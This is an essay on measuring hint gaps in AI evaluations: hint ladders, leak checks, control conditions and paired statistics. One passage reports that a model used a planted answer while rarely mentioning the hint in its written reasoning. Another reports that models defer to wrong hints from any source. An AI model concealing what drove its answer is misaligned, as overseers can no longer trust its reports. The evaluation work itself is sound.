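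Here is a full ladder of hints for proving that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. The proof starts by factoring the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1). Since 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, it is enough to show that the product is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Among three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. If n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, then one of those three numbers is a multiple of 5. If the remainder is 2 or 3, then n² leaves a remainder of 4, so n² + 1 is a multiple of 5.

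| Rung | Hint | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Everything |
| 1 | "Look at the factors." | Decide which factors matter, and why |
| 2 | "Factor n⁵ − n as far as you can, and treat 2, 3 and 5 separately." | Do the factoring and find an argument for each prime |
| 3 | "n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1). Three of these factors are consecutive numbers." | See what the consecutive numbers prove, and deal with 5 |
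| 4 | "The consecutive numbers take care of 2 and 3. For 5, consider the remainder when n is divided by 5." | Work through the remainders |
| 5 | "Remainders 0, 1 and 4 make one of the consecutive numbers a multiple of 5. For 2 and 3, check n² + 1." | Do two short calculations and write up the proof |

A model on rung 3 also receives the hints from rungs 1 and 2, so each step up only adds help. Each rung reveals roughly one new decision, and the wording is fixed. The problem is much too easy for a real test, because today's leading models will prove it every time on rung 0.

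The ladder is also written for one particular route. By Fermat's little theorem, nᵖ − n is divisible by p whenever p is prime, which settles the case of 5 in one line. A model that had started with this theorem might drop a good approach after reading rung 2. The writer can keep the lowest rungs neutral between routes, as rung 1 nearly is, or prepare a separate ladder for each route. Neutral low rungs take less work and are probably closer to what a busy supervisor would say.

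When a model lacks a fact, the tester often needs only to compare its success with and without that fact, because weaker hints may not be enough. For example, "Something in the supplier's files changed", "The dates changed" and "The day now comes before the month" are increasingly specific, but if the files contain no clue to the date order, only the last hint is enough for a reliable repair.

The writer should finish the ladder of hints before any hinted run, and without reading the model's failed attempts. Otherwise the hints tend to become corrections of one model's mistakes, which was the worry about the note in the lamp-selling simulation. A writer who needs to know how models typically go wrong can learn this from a separate set of practice tasks.

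### Checking for leaks

People who know a solution tend to overlook how much their hints give away, so a second expert who didn't write the hints should read each one before it is given to a model. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines three kinds of leak that this expert can look for. A hint may state the answer, disclose the decisive calculation, or narrow the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

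Rung 5 comes close to the last of these. The hardest step in the proof is noticing that n² + 1 covers the remainders that the other factors miss, and the hint points straight to it. The rung can stay, but a success there is weak evidence that the model was close to finding the proof. Giving the second expert the rungs in shuffled order also helps. If the expert sorts them differently from the writer, two rungs are probably too close in strength or in the wrong places.

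When a task has a short answer, searching the hints for that answer catches the most obvious leaks. van Adrichem and colleagues had a model rewrite worked solutions so that they stopped just before the answer, then searched the results for the answer. It appeared in 19 of 600 solutions to AIME problems and in 158 of 1,760 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On inspection, only four of the 19 and two of the 158 stated the answer. In the rest, the same characters appeared for another reason, such as being an intermediate value. A person therefore has to check the matches, and the search misses any hint that gives the answer in other words, such as "a dozen dozens" for 144. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) adds a second stage in which a language model judges whether the hints reveal too much.

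*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a neater check for multiple-choice questions about pictures. A model gets the four possible answers but not the question or the picture, and guesses first without the hint and then with it. If the hint improves its guesses, the hint itself must point towards the right answer. The paper combines this with a manual inspection of 100 randomly chosen hints. The guessing check needs a short list of possible answers, so it would not work for the proof.

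A few hints that leak the answer can badly distort the measurement, because their effect looks just like that of a useful hint. If one hint in ten gave the answer to a model that would otherwise have failed, the success rate would be ten percentage points higher with hints than without, even if the other nine hints were useless.

### When a hint becomes a set of instructions

In *ASI-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues gave agents four versions of each of 60 research tasks from 11 scientific fields. Only the prompt changed between versions, while the data, required results and scoring stayed the same. Making the tasks took more than 31,000 hours of work and started from over 1,300 ideas. The scores below are averages over 18 combinations of model and harness, and the token counts (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write) are averages per task.

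| Level | What the prompt contains | Average score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | The method, the equations and a detailed procedure | 50.91 | 4.35 million |
| B2 | The method, without the procedure | 29.10 | 6.91 million |
| B3 | Only the goal, the data and the required results | 26.62 | about 5.4 million |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 26.99 | about 5.7 million |

Naming the method raised the average by only about 2.5 points, while adding the procedure raised it by almost 22 more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method. That seems right, though incomplete. An agent that would have chosen a suitable method anyway gains little from being given its name.

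One task shows how far apart the levels are. The agent gets recordings of a pattern changing over time on a flat surface and has to predict how it will look later. The B2 prompt describes the kind of equation involved and lists several suitable ways to solve it, which already gives more help than a bare name. The B1 prompt identifies the equation, writes out its terms in the form the program needs, chooses one solution method and gives the formulas for each time step. The agent still has to write the program, run it and analyse the results.

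The B1 prompt may also contain something closer to facts about this particular system than to general know-how. With the B2 prompt, the agent is told that the equation's parameters have neutral names, so it has to work out what each one does. The B1 prompt shows exactly where each one belongs. An able researcher could probably work this out from the recordings, but only with effort. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from information about the system.

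A full procedure is too much help to count as a small hint, even though agents that had it still earned only about half of the available points. It makes nearly all the scientific decisions, and only somebody who has already solved the problem could write it, so a supervisor couldn't offer it after a glance at an agent's screen. It belongs above the top rung of a hint ladder, and the 24-point drop from B1 to B3 is a poor measure of how much one sentence of advice helps. The much smaller difference of 2.5 points between B2 and B3 is a better guide.

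ASI-Bench has no intermediate hints between B1 and B2, where they would be most interesting. For the pattern task, a tester could add one prompt that gives only the equation, another that also explains how to represent the surface, and a third that also names the time-stepping method. If most of the 22 points came with the equation alone, one line from an expert would help a great deal. If they came only with the last formulas, the expert would have to do most of the thinking.

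Naming the method also increased the agents' token use, which was about 27% higher at B2 than at B3, where they had to choose a method themselves. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a partial instruction can commit an agent to one approach but still leave it to reconstruct all the details. A tester should therefore record the compute used at each hint level along with the score, because a hint that saves an expert time may make the agent use more compute.

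### Measuring the size of a hint

The length of a hint doesn't show how much it helps. "Use induction" is short but can settle the hardest decision in a proof, and a full page of encouragement doesn't help with the proof at all. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) instead measures help by how improbable the model thought it was beforehand. The model has to arrive at the central idea of a research paper it hasn't seen. It asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A guide that knows the paper then picks an answer. If the model had given that answer a probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help.

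In their illustration, a model assigns a 30% probability to computer vision being the paper's field. When the guide picks it, the answer provides −log₂ 0.30, or about 1.7 bits, of information. If the model had assigned it 80%, the same answer would have provided only 0.3 bits. This may explain why naming the method had a weak effect in ASI-Bench. If most agents already expected to use that method, the name was a very small hint, however important the method was.

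Wen and colleagues also prove that if a model can reach an idea with K bits of help on average, the same system has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ of reaching it without help when it chooses answers at random according to its own probabilities. The illustration takes 7.38 bits in all, so the model has at least about a 1 in 170 chance of finding that idea alone on each try. Real papers need far more help. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits on 87 recent papers, which guarantees only about a 1 in 10²¹ chance per try. The true chance may be much higher, since this is only a lower limit.

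For an ordinary hint ladder, a simplified version would be enough. Before giving any hints, the tester could ask the model to list the approaches it is considering, with a probability for each. A hint counts as small if it names the approach with the highest probability, and large if it names one missing from the list. The probabilities may be unreliable, but unlike a hint's word count, they give some information about this particular model and task.

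### Why more help can do worse

Success does not always rise from one rung to the next. *Hint Tuning* gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, longer and longer opening stretches of the reasoning that a related model had produced on competition mathematics problems. For 68–75% of the problems, success failed to rise from at least one rung to the next.

The paper attributes the reversals to a few key steps providing most of the help, while later text can distract. The hints were raw reasoning, cut at points where the first model began to check or reconsider its work, so some may well have ended partway through a mistaken line of reasoning. Some of the reversals are probably also due to chance.

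In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help for every model they tested. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they averaged over a whole set of problems, and an average can rise steadily while individual problems switch between solved and unsolved. Their hints were also cleaner, since they came from correct solutions.

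Even in those averages, how steadily accuracy rose depended on how the researchers revealed the solution. When they hid random words and revealed more of them at each level, accuracy climbed steadily. When they instead showed only the beginning of the solution and extended it at each level, accuracy barely changed until most of the solution was visible. Hint levels that add the same number of words can therefore differ greatly in how much they help. Some models are also too weak to make much use of hints. Most of the models in one family got at most 12% of school mathematics problems right even when shown the entire worked solution except the final answer.

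This makes it hard to identify the minimal hint, the weakest rung that changes the outcome. *Hint Tuning* uses a close equivalent, the shortest stretch of reasoning that leads to a right answer, and calls it the Minimum Effective Hint. Suppose a tester works up the five rungs of the proof ladder, makes one attempt on each, and stops at the first success. If the model has a one in five chance at every attempt and the hints do nothing, it will still succeed on some rung about 67% of the time, and the tester will record a minimal hint for each of those tasks. Several attempts on every rung, including those above the first success, would expose the mistake, because success would be no more common on rung 4 than on rung 0.

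### Deciding when to give the hints

A tester can give a hint at the start, after a failure, or when the model asks. The choice between the first two depends mainly on how people will help in practice, as the earlier example of the programmer showed. When the hint supplies a missing idea, giving it at the start is usually cleanest, because the hinted and unhinted runs then differ only in the hint.

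Giving hints on request is closest to how a person works with an agent, but the results depend on both how useful the hint is and whether the agent knows to ask for it. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses. With its standard instructions, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 passed about 7% of tasks. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to insist on asking, it passed 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar efforts with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. The missing facts were the same throughout, so a tester who measured only hints on request could have reported a very small gap or a large one for the same model, depending on the harness's instructions.

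In HiL-Bench, the tester runs each task with no help, with help on request and with all the help at the start. The difference between no help and full help shows how much the information improves success, and the difference between full help and help on request shows how much the agent loses by asking badly or not at all. If this loss is large, the agent needs better instructions about asking or a better model, and more hints from people would do little to reduce it.

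An agent also needs the chance to ask questions while it works. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task descriptions. Most gaps become visible only after work begins, so a tester who takes questions only at the start will count many of these gaps as questions the agent failed to ask.

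A tester who gives hints mid-task without being asked needs a trigger that leaves no room for judgment, such as the second failed run of the program's tests. With a trigger like "when the agent seems stuck", the person watching will step in sooner for some models than for others. If the person who later supervises the agent won't know the right answer, the trigger should not depend on knowing it.

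## Setting up the comparisons that isolate the hint

When a programmer comments on a failed repair, the model also gets a second attempt, more computing time and the information that its first repair was wrong. Any of these can turn a failure into a success, whatever the comment says. A tester who only compares results with and without the hint attributes all of these effects to the programmer's hint.

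This mistake can reverse a result. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) asked small coding models to write short programs and allowed up to eight retries after a failure. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. With retries, it reached 74.9% when Verma repeated the original request without mentioning the failure, but only 68.8% when each retry came with the failed program and its test results. The feedback made the retries less useful, yet comparing 68.8% with the first attempt alone would make it look like a gain of 12.2 points.

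### Six conditions

The remedy is to add conditions that contain some of what comes with a hint but not the hint itself. Suppose the programmer in the running example now gives advice only after a repair has failed. The model again repairs 40 of 100 programs alone and 55 with the advice. These are invented scores for six conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets after a failed repair | Programs repaired |
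|---|---|---|
| 1. Alone | Nothing | 40 |
| 2. Extra attempt | A fresh attempt at the same program | 46 |
| 3. Empty prompt | Another attempt, with "That repair failed. Look again." | 48 |
| 4. Correct hint | The same, plus one sentence of good advice | 55 |
| 5. Wrong hint | The same, plus one sentence of bad advice in the same form | 45 |
| 6. Hint from someone who does not know the answer | The same, plus one sentence from a programmer who has not seen the solution | 51 |

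The first four scores split the 15-point gap into three parts. The second attempt accounts for 46 − 40 = 6 points, the prompt for 48 − 46 = 2, and the content of the advice for 55 − 48 = 7. With only two conditions, the tester would have credited the advice with all 15 points, more than twice the 7 it contributed.

Every condition should start from the same first attempts, so that the model faces the same 60 failures each time. Verma did this, and it removes one source of chance differences between conditions.

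A hint included in the model's instructions from the start doesn't give the model a second attempt or reveal that an earlier one failed. The tester then needs only to match the computing time and, in the empty condition, replace the hint with a neutral sentence such as "Work carefully".

### Extra attempts

The tester has to run second attempts to measure their benefit, because it can't be calculated from the baseline. In the example, the model repairs 40% of the programs on its first attempt. A second attempt at the 60 failures repairs only six more, rather than 24 (40% of 60), because the programs the model failed are mostly harder for it than the ones it repaired.

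In planted-hint experiments, researchers add a cue that points to one option of a multiple-choice question, then see whether the model switches to it. A correct hint can cause a switch only on a question that the model first got wrong. In a 2026 replication of these experiments, researchers collected five unhinted answers to each such question and dropped the question if any of the five was right. This removed about 41% of the data. If they had collected only one unhinted answer per question, a later success on any of the dropped questions could have been mistaken for an effect of the hint.

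Dropping the questions made sense there because the researchers wanted cases in which the hint had clearly changed the answer. For measuring a hint gap, it is better to keep such tasks and count the successes without the hint, since a hint can still turn an occasional success into a reliable one.

If automatic tests select the successful attempts in the hinted runs, they have to do the same in the unhinted runs. Without such tests, the tester can take the most common answer from several attempts. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a small model in three stages to predict the products of chemical reactions. In eight of the ten larger classes of reaction, the most common of nine answers from the first-stage model was right at least as often as a single answer from the model after all three stages.

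### Extra reasoning time

A model can also use more computing time within a single attempt. On ASI-Bench, the set of research tasks with several levels of guidance, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at two reasoning settings:

| What the prompt contained | Lower reasoning setting | Higher reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, the data and the required results | 40.86 | 51.60 |
| The same, with the method named | 42.96 | 49.57 |

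With no added guidance, more reasoning raised the score by almost 11 points. Naming the method raised it by about two points at the lower reasoning setting and lowered it by about two at the higher one, and both changes are small enough to be chance. A tester who compared hinted runs at the higher setting with unhinted runs at the lower one would have reported an 8.7-point gain from the hint (49.57 − 40.86), even though the hint seems to have had no effect.

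Using the same setting for hinted and unhinted runs isn't always enough, because a hint can make the model work longer, as naming the method did on this benchmark. The tester should therefore let the unhinted runs use as much computing as the hinted ones. This can be expensive; the higher setting raised the cost of a run from about $684 to $1,550.

More reasoning doesn't help every model. When Aneesh and colleagues asked their first-stage chemistry model to think more before answering, its average reasoning length grew from 488 tokens to 651, but its accuracy did not improve. The same request didn't help at the later stages either. The finished model had learned from short, single-pass explanations, and seems to have gained little from reasoning longer.

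### The empty prompt

People benefit more than models from being asked to review their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer multiple-choice mathematics questions, then showed them their own answers and invited them to revise. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while the other four models' stayed level or fell slightly. These five models dated from 2024 and early 2025, but two newer models from the GPT-5 series showed a similar pattern.

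Telling a model that its answer is wrong, by contrast, gives it information. On a yes-or-no question, this reveals the correct answer. On a question with four options, it rules one out, which raises the chance that a blind guess is correct from 25% to 33%. In an open-ended task such as repairing a program, it rules out only one of a vast number of possible repairs.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models hints on the questions they had got wrong, and separately told them only that their answer was incorrect and to answer again. The hints raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, and the bare notice raised it by 2.45. The two averages cover slightly different combinations of models and tests, but the notice alone may explain more than half of the apparent benefit of the hints. Two models gained about 11 points from the notice on yes-or-no questions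 about sport, but no model gained more than three on school mathematics problems.

The notice must also be true. Aneesh and colleagues told their finished chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and its accuracy was 9.2 points lower than after a neutral request to review the answer. The model had given up many correct answers. A tester who sends "That repair failed" after every repair would therefore measure something quite different from one who sends it only after failures.

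The benefit of a hint can depend on what else the model sees. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave two models difficult theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. They kept one failed proof for each theorem and varied what the model saw before it tried again. These are the results for the general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-27B, with four attempts at each of 167 theorems:

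| What the model saw along with the theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| An instruction to produce a correct, complete proof | 45 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt had failed | 33 |
| The instruction, the notice and the failed proof | 18 |
| The instruction, the notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 |
| The instruction, the notice, the failed proof and another theorem's error message | 26 or 27 |
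| The instruction, the notice and the right error message, but no failed proof | 41 |
| The instruction, the notice and another theorem's error message, but no failed proof | 39 or 47 |

Where there are two numbers, the first is for a message chosen at random and the second for one of similar type and length.

The error message more than doubled the model's success, from 18 to 40, but it only made up for the damage done by showing the failed proof. Seeing this requires a comparison with the instruction alone, which did at least as well, at 45. The right message led to 13 or 14 more proofs than the wrong ones when the model saw the failed proof, but had no clear advantage over them when it didn't. So the value of a message's content can depend on the rest of the prompt. The seven points for content in the invented example would likewise apply only to the prompt that the tester used.

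Showing a model its own failed work may hurt it by leading it to repeat that work. When Qwen saw its own failed proof, about 17% of its new attempts copied that proof exactly. When it saw a failed proof of a different theorem, under 1% of its attempts copied its earlier failure, and it proved 42 theorems. Verma found similar copying in coding models, but the harm was smaller in better models and almost absent in the largest one tested. All these models are small by current standards, so seeing its mistakes may hurt a leading agent much less.

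Of the six conditions, the extra attempt should therefore start afresh, while the empty prompt and the hints should all show the failed repair or all hide it. If they show it, the two points attributed to prompting in the example combine any benefit of the prompt with any harm from seeing the failed repair.

The wording of an empty prompt can also matter. Qwen proved 33 theorems when the prompt contained the failure notice and an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, but 46 when Li and Li left out the instruction. Some of the difference may be chance, and the second model, which specializes in proofs, showed no such rise. Still, it is safer to try two or three wordings, since the choice of wording can change how much credit the hint gets.

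### Hints that give away the answer

The conditions so far would not reveal that a hint contains the answer, and reading the model's explanation may not either. In *Unspoken Hints*, GPT-4o solved 17.53% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition without a hint. When the prompt added that a professor had given the final answer, the model solved 47.92%, but its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 4.17% of the time. When the prompt presented the answer as restricted data, GPT-4o solved 70.83% and mentioned the hint even less often.

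GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may acknowledge hints more often. But a tester can't count on it, and the safest course is to keep answers out of the hints. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan set useful rules for this:

- A hint has one to three sentences and reads like neutral background information.
- It does not state the answer or calculate the final number.
- It does not mention the letter of any option or call an option right or wrong.
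- If the answer appears in a hint, the writer tries again, up to three times. After that, the researchers mask the answer.

The ban on verdicts also keeps the hint from revealing that the model failed. Otherwise, the hint would differ from the empty prompt in both its content and the news of failure. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) also bans expressions equivalent to the answer and intermediate results that make the answer trivial to recover. For the date-format bug, "The day now comes before the month" would break the rule on intermediate results because it leaves only routine coding, while "The supplier changed its date format in March" would be acceptable under that rule.

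A hint can follow all these rules and still be useless. The small models that Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested wrote their own hints after seeing the right answers, and many of the hints were too general or contained faulty logic. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains. When a hint that follows the rules has no effect, the tester should consider whether the hint was poor before concluding that the model can't use help.

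### Wrong hints and deference

A model may follow a hint because the hint is useful, or just because somebody gave it. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases when the hint is right, so the tester also needs hints that are wrong.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured deference directly in three small models with two to three billion parameters each. They chose 800 multiple-choice questions for each model and picked one option per question, whether or not it was correct. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced "A professor" with "my friend" or "my dog". To estimate how often each model chose that option, they sampled 500 answers to each version of each question from two of the models and 200 from the third.

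They measured a hint's effect as the change in an answer's log-odds. The odds of an answer are the chance that the model gives it divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. A change of Δ in log-odds multiplies the odds by e^Δ. For the dog, the average change in Qwen was 2.40. A change of that size multiplies the odds by about 11, which would raise an answer's chance from 50% to about 92%.

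| Source named in the hint | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Gemma | A 10% chance in Qwen becomes | A 50% chance in Qwen becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor | 3.86 | 3.42 | 84% | 98% |
| My dog | 2.40 | 2.08 | 55% | 92% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead you | 0.44 | 0.44 | 15% | 61% |

The last two columns apply the average change to a single answer, but the change varied widely between questions. A hint from a friend had almost the same effect as one from the dog. The average effect was also roughly constant for answers that the model would have given between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint. When the dog's hint had a large effect on a question, the friend's usually did too, so part of the effect depends on the question rather than the source of the hint.

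Guo and colleagues also described the hint's source as a predictor with a stated accuracy. With four options, 25% accuracy is chance, so a predictor with 0% accuracy is evidence against the answer it picks. Yet when the prompt gave the accuracy as 0%, Qwen chose the predictor's answer 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, up from 49% without a hint. The models did move away from X when told "the answer is not (X)", but they failed to draw the same conclusion from the predictor's stated accuracy.

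Larger models also defer to hints, though perhaps less blindly. The 2026 replication of planted-hint experiments covered thirty models, including leading commercial ones, and all of them followed some wrong hints. They followed correct hints more often, but part of that difference comes from questions they could have answered on a second try without the hint.

All these hints named an answer, which a good hint for a hint gap does not do. But a model may also defer to a hint such as "The bug is in the date parser", and the wrong-hint condition measures how much. In the invented example, the model repairs 48 programs with the empty prompt, 55 with correct hints and 45 with wrong ones. Correct hints therefore add seven points, and wrong hints take away three. Subtracting 45 from 55 would overstate the benefit of correct hints as ten points. The three-point loss matters if the people supervising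 the model will sometimes be wrong.

A wrong hint can be misleading or irrelevant. A misleading hint makes a false but plausible claim about the task, such as "The supplier changed its currency format in March", and tests whether the model defers to it. An irrelevant hint is good advice for another task, and tests whether any specific-sounding sentence would have helped. In Li and Li's experiment, the error messages from other theorems were irrelevant hints.

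*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) also matched the layout of the feedback. Very small coding models were given their failed programs with either true facts from the test run or generic statements, in the same template and with the same number of bullet points. The models solved 15 more of 290 hard cases with the true facts than with the generic statements, but they solved just as many as with the true facts when they made fresh attempts without any feedback. In a much smaller follow-up sample, the difference between true facts and generic statements was reversed, so the evidence that the content mattered is suggestive at best.

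The wrong hint should match the correct one in length, tone and level of detail, and should name the same source. If only the correct hints come from "a senior engineer", the comparison mixes the effect of the hint's content with the effect of its source's authority. Choosing the false claim in advance also helps. *Lie to Me* (2026) picked one wrong answer at random for each question and used it in all six types of hint, so that no type had a more tempting wrong answer than another.

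### Hints from someone who does not know the answer

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners who did know it unknowingly moved their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping.

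A programmer who has seen the solution can help a model in much the same way. "Have you checked the dates?" seems to reveal nothing, but it directs the model to one possible cause out of perhaps fifty. A programmer who watches the agent live has even more chances to help, because a word of approval when the agent mentions the right idea is enough to make it pursue that idea. None of the rules against leaks would catch this. The simplest test is to get hints from a programmer who has seen the broken program and the failed repair but not the solution.

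In the invented example, the total with these hints is 51, three more than with the empty prompt. So a programmer who doesn't know the solution can supply three of the seven points that come from the hint's content, and the other four depend on knowing the solution. In ordinary work, nobody has the solution yet, so three points is the better estimate of what a supervisor's remark contributes.

The comparison would be unfair if the programmer with the solutions were also the better programmer. To avoid this, two programmers can each write hints for all 60 failures. The first sees the solutions to a random half, and the second sees the solutions to the other half. Both should have the same time limit and follow the same rules.

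Tao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people can help without knowing the answer. Participants revised models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and for nearly every model and task, they improved at least as many answers as they made worse. However, revising an answer is different from giving a hint, and today's models leave less for a non-expert to improve.

### What the controls cost and which to keep

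The first attempts take 100 runs, and each of the other five conditions adds one run for each of the 60 failures, so the whole set takes 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 runs. Repeating everything five times takes 2,000. Equal numbers of runs can use very different amounts of compute. In a longer experiment by Li and Li, an attempt given earlier failed proofs and error messages used about 9,100 tokens of input on average, against 115 for a fresh attempt. If both kinds of attempt had used the same total number of tokens, fresh attempts would have been further ahead.

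Human time is usually the tighter limit. The extra attempts and the empty prompt need almost none. If a correct hint takes ten minutes to write, 60 of them take ten hours. Writing the misleading hints takes about another ten hours. Irrelevant hints take very little time, because the tester can reuse correct hints from other tasks after checking that they don't apply. Hints from a programmer who doesn't have the solutions probably take the longest, since that programmer has to diagnose each bug. At half an hour each, 60 of these would take 30 hours.

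If a tester can run only three conditions, the best choice is usually the extra attempt, the empty prompt and the correct hint. The first attempts already give the score for the model alone, so these three are enough to divide the gap into six, two and seven points. They don't measure deference or unconscious leaks. A tester who mainly wants to know what a supervisor adds can reduce the leaks by having a programmer who has not seen the solutions write all the hints, though this takes more time. Some of those hints will be wrong, as some of a real supervisor's would be.

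## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

After the runs, the tester has two success rates: U for the model alone and H for the model with the hint. Both should come from runs with the same number of attempts and the same computing time, or U will be too low. The hint gap is H − U, but the same two rates can also give the share of failures that the hint rescued, or the share of hinted successes that needed it. These measures can rank two models differently, as with this imaginary pair:

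| Measure | Formula | Model A (20% alone, 40% with hints) | Model B (70% alone, 85% with hints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint gap | H − U | 20 points | 15 points |
| Share of failures rescued | (H − U) ÷ (1 − U) | 25% | 50% |
| Share of hinted successes that needed the hint | (H − U) ÷ H | 50% | 18% |

Model A has the larger gap, but the share of failures that hints turn into successes is twice as large for Model B. Without hints, Model B failed only 30 tasks in 100, so hints could raise its score by at most 30 points.

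The best measure depends on the decision. The gap shows a manager how much extra work the hints produce. If a person will step in only after failures, the share rescued shows how often stepping in will work. If the person who gives hints is about to leave, the share of successes that needed the hint is the most useful, because it shows that Model A would lose half of its output and Model B less than a fifth. It therefore comes closest of the three to measuring hint dependence, but it is unstable when successes are rare. By this measure, a model whose success rate rises from 1% to 3% with the hint needed it for 67% of its successes. Testers should always publish both U and H so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

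*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a measure similar to the rescue share. It scores an agent by (S − B) ÷ (R − B), where S is the agent's score, B is the score of the underlying model alone and R is the score of a specialist system. If R is a perfect score, this is the same formula as the rescue share. A lower reference score makes sense when some tasks are impossible. If the strongest hint on the ladder gets a model to only 80%, the tester can divide the gap by 0.80 − U instead of 1 − U.

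Both shares are too low if hints also make the model fail some tasks it would otherwise solve. In the earlier example, the model gained 35 programs and lost 20, going from 40 to 55 repairs. The formula gives 25% for the share of failures that hints rescued, but the actual share is 35 of 60, or 58%. The share of hinted successes that needed the hint is 35 of 55, or 64%, while the formula gives 27%.

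### The counts behind two real gaps

In the puzzle experiment by Sharma and colleagues, percentages make the results look more solid than the counts do:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles compared | 38 | 40 |
| Solved with hints | 21 (55.3%) | 20 (50.0%) |
| Solved without hints | 17 (44.7%) | 14 (35.0%) |
| Hint gap | 10.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Share of failures rescued | 19% | 23% |
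| Share of hinted successes that needed hints | 19% | 30% |

The gap is four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Opus 5.5, and nearly all of it comes from puzzles with more than one hint. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 11 of 17 such puzzles with the hints and 7 without, but it solved 10 of the 21 single-hint puzzles either way. With the hints, Opus 5.5 solved five more of the multiple-hint puzzles and one more of the single-hint puzzles. This suggests that one small hint does little, but the evidence is weak because the groups are small and puzzles that attract several hints may differ in other ways.

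With so few puzzles, scoring details matter. Sharma and colleagues left out any puzzle on which either run hit an error, so GPT-6.1 Sol's comparison has 38 puzzles instead of 40. The two missing puzzles could have changed the model's gain of four to anything from two to six. The wording of an answer can also matter, because a language model graded every answer that didn't exactly match the reference. Two of the judges the researchers compared disagreed on about 9% of the GPT-6.1 Sol answers they graded, which could change a couple of verdicts in each run.

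Leaving out runs that end in errors, such as timeouts, can also bias the gap. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest. When Sharma and colleagues reran puzzles on which Grok 4.7 had timed out, its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 50.6%. If hints help a model finish sooner, more hard puzzles will drop out of the unhinted run than out of the hinted one, and the baseline will look too high. Testers can rerun the timeouts or count them as failures in both conditions.

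### The noise floor depends on the number of tasks

On the 209 puzzles without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy changed by only 1.4 points from one run to the next, so a gap of 10.5 points looks large by comparison.

But chance changes cancel out much less over 38 puzzles than over 209. About 5% of the unhinted puzzles flipped in each direction. At that rate, 38 puzzles would have about two flips each way, and the net change from chance alone would typically be about two puzzles (the square root of four flips), or about five percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain of four puzzles is only about twice that.

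Even five points may be too low a noise floor. The models solved 70–80% of the unhinted puzzles but only about half of the hinted ones, and results rarely flip on puzzles that a model nearly always solves. Running the hinted puzzles a second time with the hints removed would give a better noise floor. Turning off the model's randomness may not remove the noise. Both models ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word, and puzzles still flipped.

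### The paired test

Since the model attempts the same tasks with and without hints, the tester can compare the results task by task. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models for Yiddish, describes the standard method, McNemar's exact test. The test ignores tasks on which both results are right or both are wrong, because they give no evidence about which condition is better. If hints made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to be solved only with hints or only without them, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

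If GPT-6.1 Sol gained four puzzles with the hints and lost none, that would be like getting four heads in four coin tosses, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Four tails would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. For Opus 5.5, six gains and no losses would give 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. The conventional threshold is 0.05, so even in this best case only the Opus 5.5 result would fall below it.

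The real p-values are probably higher. Sharma and colleagues report only totals for the hinted puzzles, but the noise floor suggests that each model lost about two. GPT-6.1 Sol would then have gained six and lost two (p = 0.29), and Opus 5.5 would have gained eight and lost two (p = 0.11). Both models improved, which is some further evidence that the hints worked. But the two results shouldn't be combined as if they came from 78 different puzzles, because the models tend to fail the same ones. In the wider test, Opus 5.5 failed 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol failed, compared with 28% of all puzzles.

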